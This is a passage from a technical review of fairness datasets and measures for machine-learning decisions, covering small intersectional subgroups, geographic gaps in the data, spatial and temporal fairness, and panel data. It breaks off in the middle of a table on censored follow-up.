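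The number of subgroups is a further problem. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count them for Europe in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. Three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups, without counting age. A dataset with 770 people in each would need about two million people, even if all the subgroups were equally large. Even if the system were perfectly fair, testing every subgroup at the usual 5% significance level would make about 130 look unfairly treated by chance.

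Measures that compare the best-treated subgroup with the worst-treated one exaggerate unfairness for the same reason, as Duong and Conrad point out. Suppose a lender approves applicants by tossing a coin. With eight subgroups of 20 people, the highest and lowest approval rates will differ by about 32 percentage points on average. With 100 subgroups of 20, they will differ by about 56.

Better software cannot make up for missing data on protected attributes. MAMMOth, a three-year EU project on bias involving several such attributes, ended in October 2025. It produced training material, an inventory of protected attributes, and tools for measuring and reducing this kind of bias. All of these would be more useful with datasets that record the attributes.

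### Statistical replies to small subgroups

In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed weighting each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population. A system passes if, for every subgroup s:

P(s) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | s)| ≤ γ

Weighting each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population keeps a handful of people from deciding the result, but it also allows larger disparities for small subgroups. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that if the limit γ is 0.01, any subgroup below 1% of the population has no protection. For example, a lender that approves half of all applicants but nobody from a 0.5% subgroup has a weighted disparity of 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, a quarter of the limit.

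Weighting can also discourage data collection. In an example by Himmelreich and colleagues, a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the subgroup's share rises to 20%, the gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). The model is no less accurate for the subgroup than before, but it now fails the test, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to leave the subgroup out.

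Maximum subgroup discrepancy, a newer measure, picks the subgroup whose share of the approved applicants differs most from its share of the refused ones. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prove in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that this is always the same subgroup the weighted measure picks, although the newer measure appears to avoid the weight. The number of records needed to estimate maximum subgroup discrepancy grows only in proportion to the number of protected attributes, whereas some comparable measures need exponentially more.

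Suppose a lender approves half of its applicants. Subgroup X makes up 20% of applicants, and the lender approves 40% of them. Subgroup Y makes up 0.5%, and the lender approves none of them. X is then 16% of the approved and 24% of the refused, a difference of eight points, while Y is 0% of the approved and 1% of the refused, a difference of one point. The search therefore reports X, although the lender treats Y far worse. This is reasonable if an auditor wants to find the disparity that affects the most people, but not if the aim is to find the people who are treated worst.

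Bayesian methods combine the data with an assumption made in advance. Ferrara and colleagues use an ordinary test when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the subgroup, and a Bayesian estimate otherwise. In effect, the estimate starts with one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal in the subgroup. If a subgroup has four members and the lender refused them all, the ordinary formula gives an approval rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, which is absurd. The Bayesian estimate is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 17%, with a 95% range from about 1% to 52%, so the data are compatible with a lender that approves half of all applicants.

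The smaller the subgroup, the more the result depends on the imaginary applicants. A subgroup with no members would get an estimate of 50%. Němeček and colleagues note that differential fairness, a popular measure that relies on such an assumption, reflects little besides that assumption when there are many protected attributes.

Gohar and Cheng suggest that models could learn about small subgroups from related ones, for example about Black women from Black men. This makes better use of scarce data and probably works well for cumulative discrimination. But it is least reliable for intersectional discrimination, which subgroup data are supposed to reveal. At lender B in the table above, white women and Black men both have an approval rate of 70%, so an estimate based partly on their rates would overstate the Black women's rate, which is 30%.

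Researchers can also report the uncertainty and let it affect the verdict. Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests of whether a model performs well enough for every subgroup. Under the optimist's test, the model counts as fair unless the data show that some subgroup falls below the standard. Under the pessimist's test, it counts as unfair until the data show that every subgroup meets the standard. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and the model is right about 16 of the 20 people in a subgroup. The range is then:

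0.8 ± 1.64 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 65% to 95%

The model passes the optimist's test because its true accuracy could well be above 70%, and fails the pessimist's because it could also be below 70%. With the same measured accuracy on 45 people, it would pass both. The pessimist's test therefore gives developers a reason to collect more data, while the optimist's may reward them for not doing so. In experiments on 18 datasets, however, scores on both tests tended to rise with more data, because the models also improved. Neither test requires equal accuracy across groups, so with enough data, a model that is correct for 99% of white men and 71% of Black women would pass both.

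*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* still compares groups but counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. It calls this part the significant excess and measures it as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. For a subgroup of 120 people with a 15-point gap to the rest of the population, the interval runs from about 6 to 24 points, so the excess is 6 points. For a subgroup of 20 people with the same gap, the interval runs from about −7 to 37 points, so the excess is zero because the interval includes zero.

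The paper also describes a training method, SAFER, that mainly corrects gaps with strong statistical support, so that a model does not lose accuracy by correcting for noise. The drawback is that a zero can mean either that the system treats a subgroup fairly or that the subgroup is too small to tell. Averaging over all subgroups makes this worse, because each tiny subgroup added to the analysis contributes another zero and lowers the overall score. A report should therefore list subgroups without a significant gap as unresolved, separately from those with good evidence of fair treatment.

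Unlike these calculations, oversampling adds information about small subgroups if it means recruiting more people from them. Recruiting 770 people from each of eight subgroups produces 6,160 records, whereas a random sample would need 154,000 to include that many people from a 0.5% subgroup. The oversampled data no longer have the same proportions as the population, so researchers have to reweight them to calculate overall rates. They also need to know who belongs to which subgroup before they choose the sample, which is difficult for attributes that nobody records. Some subgroups may have too few people to recruit. A lender with 20,000 applicants a year gets about 100 from a 0.5% subgroup, so it would need almost eight years to reach 770.

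Oversampling can also mean copying existing records or generating similar ones. Fair-SMOTE, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested, generates synthetic records to balance the training data. This may help a model learn, but it doesn't help measure fairness. If a researcher copies the records of 20 people 50 times, the formula gives a margin of about 3 points for the subgroup's approval rate, when the true margin is about 22.

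Researchers can establish some discrimination against small subgroups without a large sample. Anyone who reads a rule against headscarves can see whom it excludes. A researcher with access to a model can also test it on as many pairs of applications as necessary, each pair identical except that one applicant is, for example, an older woman with a disability. Such pairs test only the model, not an employer's staff.

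## Countries and places missing from the data

Most open fairness datasets come from the United States, and most of the others come from Europe. Recruiting more people from small subgroups does not help in countries where nobody has published suitable data. Few datasets let researchers check whether a lender or delivery company treats people worse in some neighbourhoods than in others. A table of loan decisions from Kenya would add a missing country, but researchers could use it to compare neighbourhoods only if it recorded where applicants lived. Detailed delivery records from Chicago would allow that comparison, but only for a country that is already well represented.

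### Where the datasets come from

Simson and colleagues break down the FairGround corpus by country and attribute 28 of 47 entries, or nearly 60%, to the United States. The total is puzzling because the corpus has only 44 datasets, and their list contains 25 American ones (57%). Ten of those are versions of tasks from one source, the American Community Survey. If we count each source once and leave out synthetic data, ten of 19 are American, so the US share is above half on all three counts. The older survey by Le Quy and colleagues has a similar balance, with eight datasets from the United States, six from Europe and one from Taiwan.

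To counter this, Simson and colleagues compiled a collection with at most one dataset per country or group of countries. The widest version has ten datasets, shown in the table with the protected attributes that the selection procedure paired with each.

| Country | Dataset | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Public health insurance (American Community Survey) | Race |
| Hungary, Switzerland and United States | Heart disease | Sex |
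| Netherlands | Census | Age, citizenship |
| Taiwan | Credit-card customers | Sex |
| Germany | German Credit | Age |
| Portugal | School students | Sex |
| Turkey | Heart arrhythmia | Sex |
| Slovenia | Nursery school applications | Family finances, parents' occupation |
| Worldwide | Drug use | Ethnicity |
| None (synthetic) | Invented records | Invented attribute |

None of the ten datasets comes specifically from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Only two concern credit, and none concerns hiring or welfare. Simson and colleagues themselves say the datasets are not diverse enough.

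Europe is better represented, but its data are harder to use than the count suggests. In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for a European replacement for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They wanted open tabular data, no more than 25 years old, with an outcome clearly good or bad for the person. Before they applied the limits on place, age and access, 22 datasets fitted the task. Fourteen were from the United States, two from elsewhere in the Americas, three from Europe and one from Asia, and three gave no location (these counts add up to 23, not 22). None was from Africa or Oceania.

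One of the three European datasets was too old, and the Dutch census requires approval for access. That left Student Performance, which covers pupils at two Portuguese schools and has 649 records in its larger version. A model trained on it showed almost no gap between girls and boys in statistical parity or equal opportunity, which leaves little unfairness for a method to reduce. There was a clear gap in statistical parity by age, but most pupils aged 18 or over have failed before. Legast and colleagues question whether age should count as a protected attribute here, since past failure is usually considered a legitimate predictor of exam results.

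The search covered one catalogue in early 2024, and better evidence about real decisions has since come from Europe, such as the Swedish benefit checks, although nobody can train a new model on them. For Asia, researchers have the Taiwanese credit-card data and some language-model tests built around Korean and Indian prejudices. Sony's image benchmark covers Africa well, but photographs cannot show how African banks treat applicants.

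Census records might be the quickest way to add countries. The Dutch census data are part of IPUMS International, a collection that harmonises censuses from many countries. Researchers could use it to build prediction tasks about work or education for places that have no fairness dataset today. Access requires approval, so the resulting datasets would not be strictly open, and like Adult, they would not include decisions made about people.

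Researchers outside the United States also use American data. *B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a fairness measure for spatial data, developed at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, and illustrates it with US data from ProPublica. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in Italy and Canada, tests its method on simulated residents of Atlanta.

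### Why categories do not carry over

A method that works on US data may fail elsewhere because the disadvantaged groups are different. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) warn in *Bias in AI systems* that the size of a bias, and sometimes its direction, can vary between countries because race, caste, dialect and social class are tied to local histories of exclusion. Their short review does not measure this variation, but the codes in the datasets show how a group can disappear from the data.

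The American Community Survey has nine race codes, one of which is "Asian alone". Suppose a lender in India approves 350 of 500 applicants from dominant castes (70%) and 200 of 500 applicants from Dalit castes, once called "untouchable" (40%). Under the American codes, all 1,000 applicants would normally count as "Asian alone", so the data would have a single approval rate of 55% and the 30-point gap between the two groups would not appear.

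Countries record different things under migration status, although it seems easier to transfer. The American survey records whether people were born in the country and whether they are citizens. German Credit has a code for foreign workers, and the Dutch census task uses citizenship. In the 1970s, when the German bank made its loans, a child born to Turkish parents in West Germany was normally a foreigner, while one born in the United States was an American citizen. The audit of Dutch student grants required another variable, migration background. A student born in Rotterdam to Moroccan parents may be a Dutch citizen by birth, so neither citizenship nor birthplace would reveal that background.

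Anti-discrimination law also differs between places, even within one country. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Fairness*, note that California forbids employers to discriminate by marital status, whereas US federal law protects marital status only in credit. A dataset for a new country therefore has to start from the grounds that country's law protects and the groups that people there actually treat differently.

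### Unfairness between neighbourhoods

Spatial fairness is fairness with respect to location. Lettich and colleagues treat it as a form of statistical parity in which location takes the place of the protected attribute. For every region r, people inside and outside should receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | location in r) = P(Ŷ = 1 | location outside r)

Researchers care about location largely because it can be a proxy for race, national origin or income. Saxena and colleagues cite ProPublica's finding that US drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than equally risky drivers in mostly white ones. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time* (Flynn, Guha and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in neighbourhoods with Amazon's same-day delivery.

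A gap between places does not prove discrimination. Saxena and colleagues note that US law does not forbid decisions based on location alone, and they criticise earlier methods for equalising outcomes between areas without checking whether this helped any protected group. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) argue that flood insurance should cost more on a flood plain than in a desert because the risk is higher. They consider it illegitimate, however, to lower someone's credit score merely because they live in a poor neighbourhood, since the address then serves as a proxy for economic disadvantage.

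Home addresses may also be too narrow. Lettich and colleagues consider all the places where a person regularly spends time, and give the example of people who share a place of worship, a discount supermarket and a residential block. If a lender approves 40% of them and 60% of everyone else, their movements may be a proxy for religion or income. Lettich and colleagues found no real dataset that met their needs, so they simulated 100,000 people over ten days, recording each position every two minutes, and then added unfair decisions. They would have needed artificial data anyway, because measuring how often a method detects unfairness requires thousands of datasets in which the answer is known.

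### Neighbours are not independent

Most fairness tests assume that each record is independent of the others. But people who live near each other tend to have similar incomes, schools and jobs, and therefore similar outcomes, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. A thousand applicants from ten streets therefore provide less evidence about a city than a thousand from all over it.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If n people live in neighbourhoods of m people each, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same neighbourhood, the sample is worth only this many independent records:

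effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 10,000 applicants live in 100 neighbourhoods of 100 people, with a weak correlation of 0.05 within neighbourhoods, the effective sample size is 10,000/5.95, or about 1,700. If the applicants also belong to two groups of equal size who live in separate neighbourhoods, and the lender approves about half of them, the margin of error for the gap in approval rates is about 5 percentage points, although the usual formula gives 2. An auditor who used the usual formula would report many gaps that are due to chance.

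Jafta and colleagues measured this kind of error in simulated cities where they knew the system was fair. A sound test at the 5% level should wrongly flag about 5% of fair systems as unfair. A test that did not account for legitimate clustering, such as clustering caused by local labour markets, flagged 15.9%. Tests that used a threshold from a different population flagged up to 21.0%. Calibrating the threshold on the population under audit reduced the rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%.

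With calibration, the share of unfair systems that the audit detected fell from 27.4% to 22.4%. Both figures are low, so a system that passes such an audit may well be unfair. The results come from simulations, and the exact rates would differ in real cities. But they suggest that a pass mark from Chicago would be unsafe to use in Johannesburg, and that countries without their own data cannot simply borrow a pass mark from elsewhere.

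More records would make geographical clustering clearer, but they also cannot determine how much of it is legitimate. Jafta and colleagues ask the regulator to decide, before anyone looks at the outcomes, how fine a geographical pattern a fair system may show. If the regulator allows only broad trends across the city, auditors may mistake harmless local differences for discrimination, but if it allows very fine patterns, they may explain away real discrimination, because the places where a minority lives also form a pattern.

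### How zone boundaries change the result

The result of a spatial test also depends on where the auditor draws the boundaries. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose that a city consists of four districts with 100 loan applicants each, and that the lender approves them at these rates:

| | West | East | Both districts in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 20% | 50% |
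| South | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both districts in the column | 80% | 20% | 50% |

If the auditor merges the districts by row, the north and the south both have an approval rate of 50%, and the lender looks fair. If the auditor merges them by column, the west has a rate of 80% and the east 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points. Both maps divide the same 400 decisions into two zones of 200 applicants. A lender that could choose the map could therefore influence the result of the audit, much as politicians gain seats by redrawing electoral districts.

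Changing only the boundaries in this way produces the zoning effect, and changing the size of the zones produces the scale effect. A single zone for the whole city would have an approval rate of 50% and no other zone to compare it with. Very small zones would contain too few people for a reliable rate.

The four approval rates also do not show whether the lender disadvantages a protected group. Suppose the lender treats Black and white applicants alike within each district. If half of the applicants in every district are Black, both groups have an approval rate of 50% across the city. If all the Black applicants live in the east and all the white applicants live in the west, the rates are 20% for Black applicants and 80% for white applicants. The four district rates are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a dataset that records race as well as location.

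Saxena and colleagues recommend repeating each test with several plausible sets of boundaries and reporting how the result varies. Lettich and colleagues do this with a scan. For each zone or combination of zones, they calculate how much better two separate approval rates fit the data than a single rate for everyone, and keep the largest improvement. They shuffle the decisions among the people many times, repeating the search each time. If the real data produce a larger improvement than almost all the shuffled versions, they conclude that the disparity is unlikely to be chance.

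Such a scan makes it harder to hide a gap by choosing convenient zone boundaries, but shuffling assumes that a fair system would show no geographical pattern. Jafta and colleagues object that this treats legitimate clustering as evidence of unfairness. *B-Fair* estimates how the probability of belonging to the protected group changes smoothly across the map, then compares people with similar qualifications in different places, so it needs no zones.

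All of these methods need exact or nearly exact locations. If a dataset gives only totals for the north and the south, no one can redraw the boundaries to find the gap between west and east.

### The American Community Survey tasks

The most widely available data for comparing places come from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). The paper first rebuilt the Adult dataset from the original 1994 survey to study the dataset's $50,000 income threshold. Few women and only 12% of Black people earned more than that, so a model could be right about most of them by predicting a low income. A simple model trained on Adult was right about 85% of people overall, but 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. This reverses the usual pattern, in which models do worse on disadvantaged groups.

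As a replacement, Ding and colleagues used the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Answering is compulsory, and the Bureau publishes a sample of the responses. Ding and colleagues filtered these records to make five prediction tasks, each with the age, race and sex of every person.

| Task | People included | What the model predicts | Records, 2018 |
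|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Over 16, in work, income of at least $100 | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 |
| Public coverage | Under 65, income below $30,000 | Public health insurance | 1,138,289 |
| Mobility | Aged 18 to 35 | Same address a year ago | 620,937 |
| Employment | Aged 16 to 90 | Whether the person has a job | 3,236,107 |
| Travel time | Over 16, in work | Commute of more than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 |

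The filters make the tasks less trivial. More than 90% of the general population stay at the same address each year, so a model could do well by predicting that nobody moves. Restricting the task to young adults makes it harder, perhaps too hard. The best model was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for always predicting the more common outcome.

Each task is available for the 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, which gives 255 datasets per task. The accompanying folktables software downloads the records from the Census Bureau and lets researchers define other tasks or change the income threshold.

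Ding and colleagues used the income task to test three ways of reducing the gap in statistical parity, and the results differed greatly between states. Learning Fair Representations reduced the gap by 10% in some states and barely changed it in others. Setting separate cut-offs for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall, and a model that satisfied statistical parity in the first state sometimes violated it in the second.

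They also compared one national model with a separate model for each state. The gap here is the percentage of white people whom the model predicts to have a high income minus the percentage of Black people.

| | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
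| Separate cut-offs | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Working state by state was about one point more accurate in every row, and the gap was smaller or about as close to zero. But these gaps are all national totals, so a gap of 0.3 points could hide a large advantage for white people in one state and for Black people in another, as merging the districts by row did in the lending example.

Results varied much less between years. A model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on each later year's data through 2018, but its gap in statistical parity hardly changed, with or without a correction. Five years is a short period, and the survey samples different people each year, so it cannot show how any one person's situation changed.

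Among people who earned more than $50,000, the model correctly identified a larger share of white than of Black people, and more records did not reduce this disparity. The difference was 11.5 percentage points in the rebuilt 1994 data, with about 50,000 records, and 14.8 points in the 2018 data, with 1.6 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994. About 24% of people earned more than that then, compared with 37% in the 2018 task.

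The tasks also cover only the United States, and some ethnic groups have very few members in some states. Ding and colleagues warn that testing a method on so few people may create the illusion that fairness has been dealt with. The smallest areas in the public files have at least 100,000 residents, so a rich neighbourhood and a poor one can easily fall within the same area. Researchers can use the tasks to compare a method's performance in Ohio and Texas, but not to find out whether a bank neglects one side of a city.

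### What a spatial benchmark needs

The *B-Fair* measure requires each person's location, protected attribute, relevant qualifications and outcome. Existing data usually lack at least one of these. Flynn and colleagues suggest starting with the American Community Survey, data from Uber, and records published by cities such as Chicago and New York. The table compares some of the available data.

| Data | Finest location | Protected attributes | Decision or service |
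|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey tasks | Area of at least 100,000 people | Age, race, sex | None |
| US mortgage applications | Census tract of the property | Race, ethnicity, sex | Approval or refusal |
| Chicago ride-hailing | Area of pick-up and drop-off | None | Completed trips and fares |
| Simulated Atlanta residents | Position every two minutes | None | Invented decisions |

The mortgage file gives the census tract of the home an applicant wants to buy, but not of the applicant's current home. Tracts average about 4,000 residents, so researchers can merge them in many ways and compare applicants by race within each merged area. The file has no credit scores, so researchers cannot tell whether two applicants in different tracts were equally qualified.

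A benchmark for public services and deliveries should cover everyone who could have received the service, including people who never asked for it. In 2012 Boston launched an app that detected potholes from the movement of a driver's phone. Smartphone owners were mostly well off at the time, so the app missed potholes in poorer areas. A test based only on the app's reports could show that the city repaired every reported pothole equally fast, while leaving out the potholes nobody reported.

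The outcome should also reflect what people experience. Saxena and colleagues point out that two homes at the same road distance from a hospital can have very different travel times, depending on traffic and public transport. In a dataset that records only the distance, their residents would appear equally well served.

Precise locations make it easier to identify people, especially when combined with protected attributes. If minority women with a disability make up 0.5% of the population, an area of 100,000 people has about 500 of them and a census tract of 4,000 has about 20. Adding age and occupation could easily single out one of them. The Census Bureau reduces this risk by identifying only large areas in the data it publishes, which also prevents researchers from studying neighbourhoods.

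Publishers can also move each record a short distance at random, but this can shrink the gap that researchers want to measure. Suppose that in the four-district city, the random moves place a fifth of the western applicants on the eastern side and a fifth of the eastern applicants on the western side. The measured approval rates become 68% in the west and 32% in the east, so the gap falls from 60 points to 36. Researchers could correct for this if the publisher stated how far it had moved the records.

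## Change over time and repeated decisions

Le Quy and colleagues called for datasets that cover different times and places. Researchers use "temporal" for three separate problems, and data that help with one may be useless for another.

The simplest problem is that data go out of date. Findings about German bank loans from the 1970s may not hold for people who borrow today. A single recent sample is enough to fix this.

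A fair model can also become unfair because the population changes. More women may begin to apply, for example, or a recession may put a different group out of work. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call this distribution shift. Researchers can detect it with repeated cross-sections, which sample different people from the same population at several dates.

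Decisions can also change people's later prospects. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who is refused a loan and applies to other lenders. The resulting credit checks lower the person's score, which makes another refusal more likely. To trace such effects, researchers need a log of every decision and panel data, which follow the same people over time.

| Problem | Example question | Data needed |
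|---|---|---|
| Old data | Does a finding from 1994 hold today? | One recent sample |
| Drift | Is last year's model still fair? | Samples from several dates |
| Later effects of decisions | Do refusals make future refusals likelier? | The same people through time, with every decision |

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes a central finding on the third problem: a lender that satisfies a fairness measure in every round may still be unfair over the full period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group. Much of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations because suitable records of real decisions are hard to find.

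### How fairness drifts

Most fairness benchmarks do not say when each record was made. Almuzaini, Pennock and Bhatt (2022), in *ABCinML*, used three datasets that do:

- 612,262 requests for classroom funding on the US charity site DonorsChoose, from 2005 to 2013;
- 60,287 online comments labelled as toxic or not, from 2015 to 2017;
- 636,625 Californian records from the American Community Survey, from 2014 to 2018.

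For a model trained once on the comments, with no fairness correction, the statistical parity gap ranged from 5.0 to 17.5 percentage points over the period. The income models that Ding and colleagues tested on the survey were much steadier. Drift therefore depends on the task, and a stable result on survey data is weak evidence that results will be stable for online comments or loan applications.

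Almuzaini and colleagues used the funding requests to compare schools in richer and poorer districts month by month. District poverty is not a protected attribute, so the comparison tests the method and does not measure discrimination in the legal sense. The table shows the statistical parity gap in percentage points.

| Approach | Average gap | Largest monthly gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, no correction | 30.9 | 43.0 |
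| Trained and corrected once | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Retrained and corrected every month | 7.1 | 34.9 |
| Retrained and corrected using a forecast | 6.4 | 18.0 |

Monthly retraining more than halved the average gap compared with a single correction, but the gap in its worst month was larger. The lower average did not help people whose requests fell in that month. Researchers can detect this variation between months only if the dataset includes dates.

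The forecasting method in the last row estimates the next month's mix of groups and outcomes from the previous three months, then gives more weight to training records from combinations that would otherwise count too little. Its results probably look better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose how much to rely on the forecast by looking at the same gaps they report. On the Californian data, small changes to that setting moved the gap from 9.2 points to 5.8 and then to 7.4, though these jumps may be noise because there are just five yearly samples.

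Comparisons between years can also mislead when a fixed dollar threshold defines the outcome. Le Quy and colleagues compared the shares of men and women earning more than $50,000 in each US state and found a larger gap in many states in 2019 than in 2011. Because incomes above $50,000 were more common by 2019, the gap could have grown even if women's pay had stayed the same relative to men's. A fairer comparison would adjust the threshold for inflation or set it at each year's median income.

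### Fairness added up over several periods

Suppose a lender is equally fair to two groups in each of two periods. The invented figures below count only applicants who would repay. They are based on an example in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023).

| | Group A: qualified | Group A: approved | Group B: qualified | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
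| Period one | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Period two | 10 | 9 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Both periods | 110 | 19 (17%) | 110 | 91 (83%) |

Equal opportunity holds exactly in each period, but over both periods combined, the lender approved 17% of the qualified applicants in group A and 83% of those in group B, because most of group A applied when approvals were scarce.

Researchers have proposed several long-term measures, and they disagree about this lender. Let q(t) be the number of qualified applicants from a group in period t, and s(t) the number of them whom the lender approves. Cumulative group fairness adds up the gaps from each period:

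F = Σ [s_A(t)/q_A(t) − s_B(t)/q_B(t)]

Here F = (0.10 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.90) = 0, so the lender looks fair. Some versions square each gap before adding, so that a gap against one group cannot cancel a later gap against the other. Squaring makes no difference here because both gaps are zero.

Return parity compares the total reward that each group can expect:

|R_A − R_B| ≤ ε, where R = E[Σ γᵗ r(t)]

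In this formula, r(t) is the group's reward in period t, ε is the largest difference allowed, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later periods less weight. The result depends on what counts as a reward. Without discounting, if the reward is the approval rate, both groups total 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00 and the lender passes. If the reward is the number of approvals, group A receives 19 and group B receives 91. Counting approvals also has a drawback, because a larger group would normally receive more of them even from a fair lender.

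The long-term benefit rate, which Xu and colleagues introduced, adds up approvals and qualified applicants separately before dividing:

benefit rate = E[Σ γᵗ s(t)] / E[Σ γᵗ q(t)]

Unfairness is the difference between the highest and lowest group's rate. Without discounting, this is 91/110 − 19/110, or about 65 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues object that the cumulative measure gives people different weight depending on when they apply. One more approval in group A raises the group's rate by one point in the busy first period and by ten points in the quiet second period. A lender could therefore improve its score as much by approving one person in the second period as by approving ten in the first. The benefit rate counts these people equally.

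A large difference in benefit rates does not prove discrimination. If the lender ran short of money in period one, group A applied at a bad time. But if the lender relaxed its rules because group B had started to apply, the same figures would be evidence of unfair treatment. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need a dataset that records which rules were in force at each date and why they changed.

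Researchers can calculate the benefit rate from repeated cross-sections, but only panel data show how many different people applied. Group A's ten applicants in period two could all be people whom the lender refused in period one. In that case, 19 of 100 people got a loan, nine of them on their second application.

In *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024) judge the fairness of each new decision in light of past ones. In their example, one university lecturer taught 8.5 courses over four semesters and another taught 3.5. Three more courses now need a teacher. Giving each lecturer 1.5 courses is fair within the semester but leaves the gap in their totals at five courses, while giving all three to the second lecturer reduces it to two. Their measure is one minus the gap divided by all courses taught, so the equal split scores 1 − 5/15 = 0.67 and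 the unequal one 1 − 2/15 = 0.87.

They also give old unfairness less weight over time. If past semesters lose half their weight each semester and the two lecturers share all new courses equally, the score reaches 0.99 after five semesters, or after 26 if past semesters lose only a tenth. Nobody compensates the first lecturer in either case, so the score improves only because earlier semesters count for less. This approach needs a complete log of who received what, but no data on outcomes.

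Other measures compare how much effort people who were refused in each group would need to make to be approved next time. Gohar and colleagues point out that these measures estimate future effort but leave out the effort people have already made. They call for datasets that record this past effort.

### What panel data must record

Suppose the average credit score of a lender's Black applicants falls from 620 to 600 over two years. Repeated cross-sections would show the fall, but not whether the same people's scores dropped, people with good scores stopped applying, or new applicants with lower scores arrived. Each of these changes calls for a different response, and the lender's own refusals might have caused any of them.

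In *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024) rejected the American Community Survey tasks because the data do not track each person over time.

A dataset for studying repeated lending decisions should cover changes in the lender's rules as well as track people over time. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, note that ordinary credit datasets are snapshots taken under a single acceptance rule. Ten years of records from a lender with one rule would show how applicants fared under it, but would be weak evidence about how they would respond to another.

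Selective labels make the problem worse, because a lender's decisions determine which outcomes it can learn from later. Valdrighi and colleagues use applicants accepted under earlier rules to estimate what would have happened to those the lender now refuses. They give more weight to accepted applicants whose features are common among the refused. This works only if some earlier rule had a chance of accepting people like those now refused. If a lender has never lent to anyone with a score below 500, it cannot use this method to estimate whether such applicants would have repaid.

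Valdrighi and colleagues' training method therefore encourages the lender to accept some applicants whose outcomes it cannot predict well. In partly simulated tests, the method was about as fair and performed about as well as one that had access to every outcome. They also show that, for two of their three measures, an auditor can be sure the true gap is at most ten percentage points if, for example, the measured gap is at most five and errors in the predicted outcomes distort it by at most five.

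A panel for studying repeated lending should therefore contain:

- a code that links each person's applications, with dates;
- protected attributes, and the person's finances at each date;
- every decision, with the rule in force or the applicant's chance of approval;
- repayments and defaults;
- what happens to people who stop applying.

Palit and colleagues warn that if a lender keeps refusing members of one group, they may gradually stop applying. The lender then gets no new data about those who stopped, and its approval rate for the few who still apply may look fair.

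Researchers who built simulators in 2025 and 2026 had no such panel. She et al. knew of no real-world data to check their results against, and Palit et al. write that no standard dataset shows how a population changes in response to a lending policy.

Some existing sources meet part of the need. The US mortgage file comes out every year and contains real decisions, so it suits studies of drift, but it has no code linking one person's applications. Household panels such as the US Panel Study of Income Dynamics have recorded the income and circumstances of the same families for decades, but not the scores and cut-offs that lenders applied to them. The Barcelona job-matching records cover six years of real shortlists. If the city released them with a code for each candidate, researchers could check whether people whom staff repeatedly passed over stopped looking for work there.

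### When follow-up ends too early

Even a good panel ends before some outcomes are known. A five-year loan granted in 2024, for example, has no final result in 2026. Statisticians call this censoring. Censored records still contain partial information, such as the fact that the borrower made every payment for two years, whereas selective labels leave no outcome for refused applicants.

Censoring can create a false gap between groups if it affects one more than another. The invented figures below show outcomes for two groups of people after their release from prison.

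| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested in year one | 25 | 25 |
| Records end after year one | 0 | 40 |
| Still followed in year two | 75 | 35 |
| Rearrested in year two | 15 | 7 |

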